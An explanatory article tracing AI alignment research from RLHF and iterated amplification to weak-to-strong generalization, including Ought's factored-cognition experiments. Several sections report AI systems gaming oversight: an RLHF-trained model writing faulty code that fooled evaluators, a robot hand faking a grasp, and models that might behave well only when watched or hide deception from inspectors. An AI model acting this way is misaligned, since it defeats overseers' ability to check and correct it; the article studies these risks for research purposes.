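# From iterated amplification to weak-to-strong generalization: how AI alignment research dropped a method and kept its problem

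## Supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor

Iterated amplification is a method for training artificial intelligence (AI) systems on tasks that people find too hard to judge. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI proposed it in 2018 as an approach to AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend. The method splits a hard task into pieces small enough for a person to judge, has copies of the current model help with the pieces, and trains the next model on the combined result. It has since lost most of its prominence, but a family of later methods still addresses the problem behind it, which is how a person or a weaker model can train and check a more capable system. The person or model that supplies the judgments is called the overseer.

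### Training from human judgments

The standard technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its modern form goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train agents on goals that people can recognize but can neither demonstrate nor write down as a formula. One example is a backflip by a simulated robot. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers spent two hours writing a formula that rewarded backflips. The resulting flip was clumsier than one an agent learned from about 900 yes-or-no judgments, which took an evaluator less than an hour.

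While the agent acts in its environment, a person watches pairs of clips of its behavior, each a second or two long, and marks which clip is better. At the same time, a second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict the person's choices, and reinforcement learning adjusts the agent to get higher scores from the reward model. The person sees under 1% of the agent's behavior, and the reward model scores the rest.

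The link between scores and choices is a short formula. Write R₁ and R₂ for the reward model's total scores on the two clips. The predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

The predicted chance that one option is chosen over another depends only on the difference between their scores. A lead of one point predicts a 73% chance of being chosen, and a lead of three points predicts 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Chess ratings work in much the same way.

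Christiano and colleagues assumed that the person answers at random 10% of the time, which treats human error as noise that is equally likely to favor either option. But if people make the same mistake every time, the fitting procedure can't distinguish the mistake from a preference. The reward model then learns the mistake, and the agent is rewarded for behavior that people wrongly preferred.

Developers of language models later replaced the clips with pairs of written answers and kept the rest of the scheme.

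### Output that only looks good

The problem appeared in the first experiments. OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Because the researchers could see what was wrong, they were able to fix it by drawing thick lines into the scene to help evaluators judge depth.

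Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured what happens when evaluators do not see it. They needed ground truth, meaning labels known to be correct independently of the overseer under study. For programming problems, they used each problem's full set of automatic tests, 34 on average. Their evaluators were ten students of computing and electronics, who had ten minutes per program, could run the code, and earned more for correct verdicts. In a pilot study, such evaluators had written two or three simple tests and judged the program by the results, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing each problem's two simplest tests.

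After the model was trained, the students approved 14.3 percentage points more of its programs, but the share that worked barely changed. The share of wrong verdicts rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read, contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for, and still passed the tests the students thought to write.

The models were small and a reward based on two easy tests is crude, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for current systems. But the crude reward doesn't explain the whole effect. Wen and colleagues ran a second experiment, on reading comprehension, with a reward model built from ordinary users' votes on chatbot answers. Approval also rose there, by 9.4 points, with little gain in correctness. The researchers did not set out to train a misleading model in either experiment.

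Giving evaluators more time would presumably help, but people can give poor feedback on hard examples even with perfect information and extended time, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023).

### A million lines of code

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. Human reviewers would not be able to tell reliably whether the code follows the user's intentions and is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly.

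This was a thought experiment in 2023, but in 2026 Jarred Sumner, the developer of Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, used Anthropic's coding models to rewrite it in another programming language, Rust. Anthropic says the models produced a million lines in under two weeks. It is not a neutral source, since it bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, as he discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). At an assumed 500 lines an hour, one reviewer would need 2,000 hours, about a working year, to read the result once.

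Much of the checking consisted of running Bun's existing tests, all of which passed before the new code replaced the old. Nineteen regressions surfaced afterward, and according to Anthropic, the developers have fixed them all.

That is a good outcome, but the task was about as favorable as one could pick. The old program already defined correct behavior, and the tests checked the new code against it. Software for a new purpose starts with no such program or tests. The nineteen faults are also only the ones somebody ran into, so the count would miss any weakness that no test exercises and no user encounters.

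Human review is already under some strain in ordinary software work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company under a mandate to double its output. The company kept up by replacing some human review with automated review, and the human review that remained became less thorough. Quality did not obviously collapse, since developers submitted 1.8 times as many changes as before but withdrew only 1.4 times as many. However, withdrawals reflect only the errors that someone noticed.

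### Scalable oversight

A reviewer may not have enough time to check a piece of work, or may be unable to check it no matter how much time they have. The term "scalable oversight" first referred to the shortage of time and later came to cover both problems.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced the problem of scalable oversight with the example of an office-cleaning robot. The designers want to know how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody can spend hours on every training example, so they rely on quick checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot can pass those by sweeping the mess under a rug. The paper proposed research on how to train a system over many examples with only a small number of careful evaluations. It assumed that those evaluations were sound and that their only drawback was the time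 they took.

The emphasis had moved by 2022, when *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined scalable oversight as the ability to supervise models reliably even after they reach and pass broadly human-level performance. A larger budget for careful human evaluation doesn't solve this problem, because even careful evaluation may be wrong. In this later and now usual sense, scalable oversight means methods that keep supervision reliable when the supervised system is more capable than the unaided overseer. The difference between their capabilities is the capability gap.

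Cost still limits supervision. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes for the sake of argument that assisted humans could judge any single action of a very powerful model, but points out that having them judge every action would be too expensive. Developers therefore leave most of the judging to cheaper models, which are typically weaker than the systems they oversee, so saving money creates another capability gap between supervisor and system.

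Nobody has a good way to measure the gap in ability between a model and its supervisor, so researchers often compare the computing power used to train each model. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, calls this a pretty imperfect proxy in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, because models and people are good at different things. A model can be far ahead of its supervisor on one part of a task and behind on another.

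Most of the optimism in the field rests on the hope that checking work is easier than producing it, as with the backflip or a sudoku. Leike gives a rough measurement from OpenAI's early work on instruction-following models, where the gap between what its contract workers could write and what they could judge corresponded to a factor of 100 to 1,000 in training compute. If that is right, human feedback keeps working for a while after models overtake the people who give it. But the figure comes from the everyday requests that customers sent to OpenAI at the time, and Leike acknowledges that evaluation may be no easier than generation on some tasks. The evaluators' advantage is also fixed, so models that keep pulling further ahead of them will eventually exceed it unless something increases that advantage too.

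### Sandwiching

All of this is hard to test, because if the overseer cannot tell whether the model is right, the experimenter usually cannot either. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a way around this called "sandwiching", which Bowman and colleagues turned into an experimental design. The researchers choose a task on which the model is better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model by any method they like, without the experts' help and without reading anything the experts have written. The experts grade the result only at the end.

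Cotra uses medical advice as an example. A language model was trained on more medical research than any clinician has read, but also on much debunked research and amateur opinion. Cotra asks whether people with no medical training can get only the sound advice out of it, without consulting a doctor or a textbook. If their method keeps working on the first attempt across many tasks, that is some reason to trust it where no expert exists. Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified trial in which people questioning a fallible chatbot did better than either the chatbot or the people alone.

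Applying the results of such tests to real use is still an extrapolation. Sandwiching needs someone who outperforms the model, and tasks where such a person exists become scarcer as models improve. A model might also behave well only when it can be caught. Ansh Radhakrishnan, a researcher at Anthropic, notes in *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization* that a model could probably distinguish the domains where people have the answers from those where they don't, and behave differently in each.

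### Two strategies

In the same essay, Radhakrishnan draws the distinction that most researchers now use to sort the field. Ordinary machine learning relies on labels from someone more capable than the learner. When the labeler is less capable, researchers can try to strengthen the supervision signal by giving the overseer enough help that the overseer and helpers together are more capable than the system being trained. Or they can accept a weak signal and try to make the model generalize well from it, so that it ends up better than the labels it learned from.

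Most proposals since 2018 strengthen the signal. In iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling, models from earlier rounds assist the overseer. In debate, two models argue before a judge. AI critics point out flaws that a human reader might miss. Prover–verifier games train a strong model to write solutions that a weaker one can check. They change the work more than the checker, but they also aim to make the checker's verdict trustworthy.

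The main example of the other strategy is weak-to-strong generalization. Burns and colleagues reason that a model able to write complicated code probably also represents internally whether the code does what the user asked. If so, the overseer does not need to teach it the difference, and imperfect labels may be enough to elicit that knowledge. The danger is that the model instead learns to reproduce the overseer's mistakes, since the training rewards this.

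Bootstrapping, in which each generation of models supervises the next, fits under either heading because the intermediate model may help a person judge or may label data for its successor.

The vocabulary is not quite settled. *Is weak to strong generalization an alignment technique* points out that under the broad definition of scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization looks more like a laboratory model of the whole problem than a rival method. Radhakrishnan wants researchers to treat the two strategies as a single line of work and mix them freely. For example, a reward model could learn from human judgments made with AI help and then have to generalize beyond them.

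The strategies differ most in what justifies trusting an answer. Samuel Bowman, presenting his debate research in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, wanted every trusted answer to trace back to a person who fully understood why it was correct. He conceded that the approach is stuck if even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge. Generalization doesn't have this limit, but on questions nobody can check, it requires what Leike calls a "leap of faith on generalization". Leike dislikes relying on this, partly because a very capable model could be expected to recognize when its overseers are doing so.

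### What to ask of each method

Results for these methods are hard to compare directly, because the experiments use different tasks, models and baselines. Three questions make it easier.

Experiments on supervising stronger systems nearly always rely on ground truth somewhere. In their main experiments, Burns and colleagues train the weak supervisor, a small model, on correct labels. They need correct labels again to measure success, which is the share of the performance gap that weak supervision recovers. They acknowledge that such labels will not exist for tasks humans cannot evaluate. In Bowman's debates, the judges learn from being told whether they were right. Using correct answers only to grade an experiment does not weaken its conclusion, but a method that needs them to work does not yet address the problem it was designed for.

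Plain human feedback assumes, without proof, that evaluators' errors are mostly random. When the errors are systematic, the result is programs like the ones that fooled the students in Wen's study. Each successor method replaces this with another unproven assumption, such as that hard tasks can be broken into easy ones, or that a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

There is the least evidence about what happens as the capability gap grows, and the two strategies have been tested on gaps of different sizes. Radhakrishnan explained why around the end of 2023. An overseer that takes part in a debate or reads a critique must at least be able to follow instructions. The best models of the time had only just become good enough for such methods to work at all, so experimenters could not use an overseer much weaker than the system. Weak-to-strong experiments could span a much larger gap, with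 a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 and a student at the level of GPT-4, because a supervisor that only provides labels doesn't have to understand anything it is told.

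## How iterated amplification was meant to work

Christiano designed iterated amplification to keep the capability gap between the model and its overseer small throughout training. The overseer is a person working with several copies of the model, so each improvement in the model also makes the overseer more capable.

### The procedure

A person, H, receives a question that is too hard for a model, X. H splits it into subquestions, gives each one to a copy of X, and uses the replies to write an answer. H and the copies form a system called Amp(H, X). This step is called amplification because H can answer more with the copies' help than alone.

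The combined system is slow, since every answer takes human time and several runs of the model. The developers therefore train a new X to give the same answers directly, without H. This is distillation. The new X then takes the place of the old copies, H can tackle harder questions, and the cycle repeats:

new X = Distill(Amp(H, old X)).

H stays the same person throughout. Only the assistants improve.

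Accounts differ on how capable the model is at the start. Cotra (2018), in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, imagines a first model that already does office work almost as well as H. H has one copy of the model schedule a client's meetings, another order lunch and another balance the budget. In OpenAI's implementation, X begins by answering at random. At first H ignores X's useless replies, and X learns to answer the questions that H can answer unaided.

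Cotra compares the scheme to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. Its neural network suggests moves, a search looks ahead to find better ones, and the network then learns to predict the search's result. Unlike a game of Go, which ends with a winner, amplification has no final score. What counts as a good answer depends on how H splits the question and combines the replies.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. The human expert, H, might ask copies of the model, X, separately about usefulness, cost and risks, and the copies might split the question of usefulness by route and by group of passengers. H then decides how to weigh the benefits and which risks are acceptable, and X is supposed to learn these value judgments along with the facts.

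### One question through two rounds

A small version of one of OpenAI's test problems shows how this works. Eight lockers each contain a slip with the number of another locker. Locker 1 points to 4, locker 4 to 2, locker 2 to 7, and locker 7 to 5. The question is where you end up if you start at locker 1 and follow four slips. Suppose H can open at most two lockers or ask at most two subquestions per problem.

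In the first round, X can't answer any questions yet. H can't answer the four-step question but can answer two-step questions by opening lockers. Two steps from locker 1 lead to locker 2, and two steps from locker 2 lead to locker 5. After training on many answers like these, X can answer two-step questions immediately.

In the second round, H answers the four-step question. H asks one copy of X where two steps from locker 1 lead and gets locker 2. H then asks another copy where two steps from locker 2 lead, gets locker 5, and gives that as the answer. X then trains on four-step answers. A third round would cover eight steps and a sixth would cover 64, although H never handles more than two subquestions at a time.

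X only has to give the same answers, so it may find a shortcut instead of following the slips one by one or copying H's way of splitting the problem. This makes the distilled model fast, but it also means that nobody can assume the model reasons in the steps H approved.

### Humans consulting HCH

If distillation lost nothing, the model X would answer as the human H would with help from earlier copies of X, and those copies would answer as H would with help from still earlier ones. The final model would therefore give the same answer as an enormous tree of people, each handling one small question and consulting the people below. If each person asked ten subquestions, the sixth level below the top would contain a million people.

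Christiano called this ideal HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". He considered it the best precise definition available of the judgment a person would reach with far more thought than anyone has time for. According to *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020), training would reach HCH only with infinite data, model size and training time. HCH is still useful for analysis because it lets researchers consider whether such a tree would be wise and safe separately from how closely a real model would match it.

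Hubinger thinks there is some reason to trust the tree, since it is made up entirely of people and the developers can control what they do. But he accepts that these people might follow a harmful policy, by accident or on purpose.

The definition is also circular. A reader commenting on Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) pointed out that many different systems, some of them strange, might satisfy the definition. In the extreme case where H always repeats whatever the assistant says, any set of answers is consistent with it. A tree of limited depth avoids this problem because the people on the bottom row have to answer without help.

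### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the procedure on five kinds of puzzle. One was the locker problem, with up to 64 lockers and 63 steps. In the other four, the model had to find the value of a variable from a chain of definitions, the sum of a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern, the distance between two points in a network, or the label of a connected group of points.

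X was a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. It took the whole puzzle as input and answered questions about it. A short hand-written program served as H. The program did not have access to the whole puzzle, but it contained a correct method for splitting every question. To limit the number of calls to this program, the researchers trained another model, H′, to imitate its decisions. H′ and the copies of X then produced the answers used to train X. All of these steps ran in parallel, as one continuous process instead of the separate rounds in the locker example.

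The experiments compared amplification with ordinary supervised learning, in which a model trains on the correct answers. Both methods solved the puzzles, though amplification had at worst a modest slowdown and used about twice as much computation per question. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting program, depending on the puzzle.

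X was learning from a target that kept changing and that depended on X's own earlier answers, so its mistakes could have compounded, but in these puzzles they did not.

X never trained on the true answers to the questions it was learning to answer. But the method for splitting those questions was correct by construction, and whenever H asked for a basic fact, such as the number in a particular locker, it received the true value instead of X's guess. For a question about transit policy, nobody can supply a splitting method guaranteed to be correct or true values for the basic facts.

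Christiano and colleagues stated that the experiments gave no evidence about whether people can break down interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn such messy breakdowns. The experiments also used a ready-made set of questions that covered all the necessary subquestions. A developer would normally have to construct such a set. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) described the idea as in its very early stages and said that experiments with real people would come later.

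### Three assumptions

Iterated amplification requires hard tasks to be decomposable. OpenAI assumed that a person can split any piece of a task into clear smaller components and can carry out the smallest ones, such as judging whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. Christiano and colleagues argued that the splitting need not be efficient. If ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, X can still learn something from them. The copies can also work one after another, and they have no office politics. Human organizations outperform individuals without either advantage.

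That is a good argument that amplification can help once. Cotra's stronger requirement is that at least some people can keep applying it until they reach arbitrarily high ability. This could fail if hard problems require something that a tree of people cannot reproduce, such as Hubinger's example of an intuitive flash of insight. In 2018 researchers had little evidence besides analogies, though they later tested decomposition with human participants.

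In distillation, the new model must act as Amp(H, X) would have, without picking up other aims or dropping something H cares about. Cotra hoped to achieve this with narrow training methods such as imitation, which leave little room for new behavior. She also required that the amplification step introduce no harmful aims, since a group can do things that none of its members intended.

Distillation must not lose too much ability either. In the 2018 experiments, X was always less accurate than the combined system it imitated. Suppose ability could be measured as a single number, and amplification raised it by 10%. If distillation then lowered it by 5%, the model would improve by 4.5% each round, but a 10% loss would make it 1% worse.

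The method must stay competitive with unsafe training, because it does little good if developers who skip it get much better systems for less money. Hubinger distinguishes the cost of training from the usefulness of the finished system. A distilled model should cost no more to run than any other model of its size, but Cotra left the cost of training as an open question. The twofold cost in the toy experiments is weak evidence on this question, because a program did the work of H there at almost no cost. Christiano thought that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom the approach.

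### How errors compound

If an answer depends on 100 steps and each step is 99% reliable, all 100 succeed only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). With 1,000 steps, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. This assumes that errors are independent and that any one of them makes the answer wrong. Many real tasks can tolerate some errors, but in amplification the next model trains on the wrong answers and reproduces them.

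The 2018 experiments showed a mild version of this. The combined system was slightly less accurate on each level of questions than X was on the level below, because it needed several correct replies from X to get one answer right.

A standard remedy is to ask three copies and take the majority answer. If each copy is wrong with probability p, the majority is wrong with probability

3p² − 2p³.

An error rate of 1% falls to about 0.03%, and all 100 steps then succeed 97% of the time.

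Voting helps only if the copies make different mistakes. Three copies of one model will often fail on the same questions, and if they all fail on the same 1%, voting changes nothing. The vote itself also has to be reliable, a problem Schulman (2003) discusses in connection with John von Neumann's work on computing with faulty components. If each input is right more than half the time but the component that takes the vote errs at least one time in six, the result is less reliable than a single input.

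Voting on open-ended questions is harder still. Christiano imagined a case with 99 acceptable answers and one bad one. Three sensible copies might each vote for a different good answer, and those answers would then tie with a bad one chosen by a single other copy. In 2016 he proposed that the copies discuss the problem, each suggest an action, and then vote for every suggestion they approve of. The scheme requires that well-intentioned copies be better than chance at recognizing good suggestions, and that no copy be much more capable than the others, because a malicious one could steer the group toward harm that the rest fail to notice.

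Christiano worried mainly about copies that stop trying to help, and less about honest mistakes, which mostly make the system less useful. He considered some form of error correction essential because cascading failures could otherwise be fatal to the approach.

Such correction was easy in the 2018 puzzles. In the network task, H could check whether two points were connected, and it returned a question mark when X's replies were inconsistent. These checks worked because H received true answers about individual connections. Debate research later found long arguments whose flaws nobody could locate, and a vote among copies would not obviously help with those.

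### Yudkowsky's objections

Christiano invited criticism of his approach, announcing a *Prize for probable problems* in March 2018. He paid $5,000 for a post by Wei Dai and the surrounding discussion about the difficulty of learning corrigibility (a system's willingness to accept correction) in small pieces. He also paid Eric Langlois $3,000 for arguing that it would be harder than expected to protect an amplified system against inputs that make it misbehave.

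The most sweeping critique came that May from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who published it with Christiano's replies inserted. Yudkowsky started from the idea that a system made of well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning. If thousands of kind people each carried out one step of a computer program without knowing what the program did, their kindness would not affect the outcome. He thought the people in Christiano's tree could end up in the same position, since each would work for a day on a fragment of the task and nobody would see the whole.

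Christiano replied that systems become dangerous when some process inside them optimizes for the wrong thing. He wanted to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them without creating one, and repeat. He said he was not relying on the broader claim that good parts make a good whole. His narrower claim is easier to defend, but he conceded that well-meaning agents could still carry out a harmful optimization together. He thought that whether they can become more capable without doing so depends on how far thinking can be decomposed.

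Yudkowsky had a test case for that question. Suppose each person starts out knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra in a day, and then a new person takes over. He didn't see how any number of them could invent an advanced technique for training neural networks, unless they were blindly operating a machine that understood it. Christiano had raised a similar difficulty himself in 2016, when he asked how people who had never studied calculus could write a good textbook on general relativity in one-day shifts. He replied to Yudkowsky that the two of them should find simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and run the experiment.

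They agreed more about imitation. Yudkowsky liked the idea that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person. Ordinary training doesn't provide this assurance. If developers reward a program for solving a Rubik's Cube, they can verify that it solves the cube, but it is much harder to verify that it doesn't also send out hidden radio signals. However, he thought exact imitation would require an AI system more powerful than the person, and that developers would need to align this system before they could use it. An inexact imitation might pass every test a person could devise and still send out hidden signals.

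Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said that his plan didn't depend on it. He wanted a smarter, amplified overseer with some view into the model's internal workings to look for hidden side effects. He also wanted separate methods for finding the situations where the model would behave worst. He said that both problems were hard and that he would largely give up hope for the approach if either proved impossible.

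Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme could produce an aligned and powerful system only if the developers already had one. Christiano agreed that most of the difficulties were real, but thought that rival approaches would face them too. He described amplification as a plan with several large pieces missing. The 2018 experiments addressed none of the missing pieces that he and Yudkowsky argued about.

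### A model with other goals

The dispute over imitation is one case of a more general problem. "Outer alignment" is the question of whether people would want a model to pursue its training target, and "inner alignment" is the question of whether the trained model actually pursues it. Even if Amp(H, X) always gave excellent answers, a model trained to reproduce them might acquire some other goal. It could match the answers during training and then behave differently once people rely on it.

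Hubinger, who had worked on this problem with Christiano's guidance, agreed that amplification is mainly a proposal for outer alignment. It supplies a better training target but needs a second method to make sure the model adopts it. He pointed to his own *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which addresses models that perform well in training but behave unacceptably on some later input.

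Hubinger's overview describes two ways of adding such a method to amplification. In the first, the combined system regularly inspects the model it is training, using tools that reveal the model's internal workings and inputs designed to provoke bad behavior. If it finds deception, the developers can fix the model or start over. The inspections have to be frequent enough to catch deception before the model begins to hide it. In the second, the combined system estimates how likely the model is to do something catastrophic, and training lowers that estimate while also teaching the model to imitate.

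In both versions the inspector is at least as capable as the systems whose answers the model learned to imitate. Hubinger warns that this may not be enough, because it might be easier for a model to hide deception than for the inspector to find it. The model could also become more capable than the inspector by finding a more compact way to do what the combined system does. He considers such compression necessary to keep training practical, so the inspector is not guaranteed to remain more capable than the model.

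## What experiments on splitting up tasks found

In OpenAI's 2018 puzzles, a program that could already split every question took the place of the person. Ought, a non-profit research group, wanted to learn whether people could split up real questions. Its hypothesis, which it called factored cognition, was that people can do hard thinking as many small tasks, even if each person sees little of the whole. Language models of the time couldn't reason well enough to take part, so Ought used people in place of the copies of the model.

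### Question trees

Ought's co-founder described the design in a talk, *Factored Cognition* (Stuhlmüller, 2018). Each participant receives one question in a "workspace" and can answer it, take notes or ask subquestions, which go to other participants in their own workspaces. Participants can't see each other's workspaces, and each has perhaps 15 minutes. They pass on long material as a pointer, a reference that others can open when they need it. Without pointers, a question about why the hero of a novel crashed his car would have to include the whole novel.

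A tree of such workspaces can run any algorithm. To multiply two large numbers, for example, a participant can ask others for several smaller products and add up the replies. Stuhlmüller concluded that if the tree fails on some problem, it must be because people can't assemble the right program out of short tasks. Like Yudkowsky, he expected particular trouble with problems that people normally solve by building up concepts over a long time, such as exercises from the middle of a mathematics textbook. He admitted he didn't quite see how people with 15 minutes each would solve them.

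The first trials used much easier material. Ought (2018) ran seven one-hour online sessions with seven to ten participants each. Most sessions used reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test, and in most a participant had 90 seconds per workspace. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so participants finished only a few. Ought thought they could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time and practice. It also doubted that the sessions had tested the core difficulty of the problem, and called factored cognition neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard.

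### Programming in relay

Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of OpenAI's 2018 amplification paper, had suggested a simpler game without a tree. Programmers take turns on one problem, each working for ten minutes before handing over to someone new. Ben Goldhaber ran the game for Ought in the autumn of 2018 with puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems. A participant working alone might have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

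By Ought's count, 98 people signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 problems, about 47 hours of work in all. They solved four, partly because 15 of the problems had fewer than five attempts and so received less than an hour's work each. Longer chains of attempts also failed. In one, 41 players made substantial progress, but a faulty line of code that set the first digit of a number wrongly was still there at the end, because ten minutes was too short for anyone to find it.

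One participant remembered opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading them. Turns went better when an earlier player had left a job that a newcomer could do without understanding the full problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Factored cognition predicts this, but players rarely managed to set up such jobs for each other.

Ought never had the same people try to solve the same problems alone, so nobody can tell how much of the failure came from splitting up the work. Some participants could not have solved the puzzles however long they had, and participants took over work that contained strangers' bugs.

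### From producing answers to judging them

In March 2019 Ought stopped having participants split up the work of producing answers and had them split up the work of judging finished answers, which it called factored evaluation. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that the trees of subtasks for producing answers had become enormous, and that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Judging also fits machine learning better, because a demonstration doesn't show a model how bad a near miss is, while a person's choice between two answers can be used directly as a reward.

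In the new game, a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One gave an honest answer, and the other tried to convince the judge of a plausible but false one. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each question started a new round, in which a different judge chose between the experts' answers to it. Nobody could misquote the review, so the quotations provided a small amount of ground truth.

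Ought had hoped that good strategies would emerge as players competed. Many of the strategies that emerged relied on the particular rules or on the habits of music critics. One tree ran for over two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments among 22 people, and never reached a verdict. To keep the games short, Ought then let the two experts agree on one branch to pursue and concede the rest. Ought acknowledged it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

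### Forty-nine arguments about film reviews

Saunders, Rachbach and colleagues (2020) ran a more controlled test in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, fixing the arguments before any judge saw them. An expert, in practice an Ought employee, read a complete film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they considered at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. That opinion served as the ground truth. The same expert then built an argument for the claim, even if it was false, and a second expert picked quotes from the review that might undermine it.

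The researchers presented each claim to judges at three depths, without showing any judge the review. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotes for and against it. At depth 2, the claim had several supporting subclaims, each with its own quotes. One judge might see the claim and its subclaims and estimate how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Another might check a single subclaim against its quotes.

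At least four judges rated each step from 0% to 100%. The researchers combined the ratings by taking a chosen percentile, where the 50th is the median and the 1st is close to the lowest rating. A step passed if the result exceeded a chosen threshold, and a tree counted as true only if every step passed.

An argument for a false claim should contain at least one bad step, so under this rule judges can reject the argument by catching that step. But a true claim passes only if judges accept every step of its argument. If judges pass a sound step 90% of the time, they accept an argument with five sound steps only 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

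The experts built 51 trees. Of these, 49 received enough ratings at every step for the main analysis (24 for true claims and 25 for false ones). The judges gave 2,722 ratings in total. In the results below, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims the method accepted, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were right.

| Depth | What a judge saw | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
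|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The claim alone | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | The claim with quotes | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | One step of a longer argument | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

These figures overstate how well the method worked. The researchers chose the percentile and threshold after seeing the data, separately for each depth, to get the highest recall with precision above 80%. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 51%. At depth 0 the judges had no basis for judging the claims, and when they had to guess they were right about only 20 of the 51, yet the fitted settings produced an accuracy of 55%. Precision at that depth was perfect because the settings accepted only two claims, and both happened to be true.

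Factored cognition depends on deeper trees working better than shallow ones, but the study could not show that they do. At depth 1 the method accepted nine true claims and two false ones, and at depth 2 it accepted ten true claims and one false one. Some judges at depth 2 also saw more text than those at depth 1, which should have helped them.

The result at depth 2 was also fragile, because it depended on giving the most skeptical judge something close to a veto. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, precision fell to 0.60 and accuracy to 0.59. With the median and a threshold of 75%, precision was again 0.60, and the method accepted only a quarter of the true claims. Judges disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe what they read, including most of the steps in arguments for false claims.

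### Where the judges went wrong

One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite China's ban on the film. The argument for it had four subclaims: that the reviewer emphasized the film's political statements about Chinese history, emphasized its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban.

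The judges of the top step had to assume that all four subclaims were true and decide whether the claim followed. It didn't, because the reviewer wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history, and none of the subclaims connected the excitement to the politics. The judges overlooked this gap. The second expert couldn't point it out because the rules allowed only quotes from the review, which was written before the argument and so had no passage describing the gap.

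Saunders and colleagues examined nine false claims that judges had accepted under one group of settings. In eight of them, the judges had failed to notice missing evidence. In eight, mostly the same ones, some step was too complicated, even though splitting had made the pieces short.

Better judges would have fixed some of these mistakes, but others came from the splitting itself. One claim said that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the characters "kids" and "brats", which the reviewer meant as a comment on their immaturity, since one of them was a college graduate. If S is the false claim, q the quote and t the full review, the researchers described such cases as

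P(S | q) > 0.6 but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

A judge who read only the quote and believed the claim was reasoning correctly. The evidence against the claim was scattered through a text of perhaps 5,000 characters, and a rebuttal was limited to 200.

Judges also rejected 12 true claims under these settings. In six cases the review supported the claim only indirectly, for instance through a paragraph that conveyed admiration for a film although no single sentence praised it. The experts' mistakes in building the argument contributed to eight of the rejections. In five, it was ambiguous whether the claim was true, so the ground truth was less reliable than the 90% rule suggests.

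Saunders and colleagues proposed deeper trees, written rebuttals and simpler steps, but had not tried them. They hoped a tree of depth 5 would eventually settle questions about whole collections of books. Ought instead turned to building Elicit, a research assistant. In 2022, Stuhlmüller said that choosing a suitable task had been about as hard as choosing the right mechanism. When an experiment failed, Ought could not tell whether the mechanism was at fault or would have worked on a simpler task.

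### The argument from bureaucracies

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought the outcome had been predictable. In August 2022 he published an attack on problem factorization, the strategy of splitting up problems, though he called his own attack uncharitable and harsher than his considered opinion. He described HCH, Christiano's idealized tree of people consulting people, as an infinite bureaucracy.

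Supporters of the idea pointed out that everyone in the tree would be trying to help. Wentworth replied that most real bureaucrats are trying to help too. He thought organizations struggle because it is hard to coordinate people and define clean boundaries between their jobs, and good intentions don't make it easier. His example was a business owner who has a lawyer draft a contract. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but an owner who also knew the law would usually get a better contract. People have had centuries and a strong financial incentive to solve this problem, but they have no general solution.

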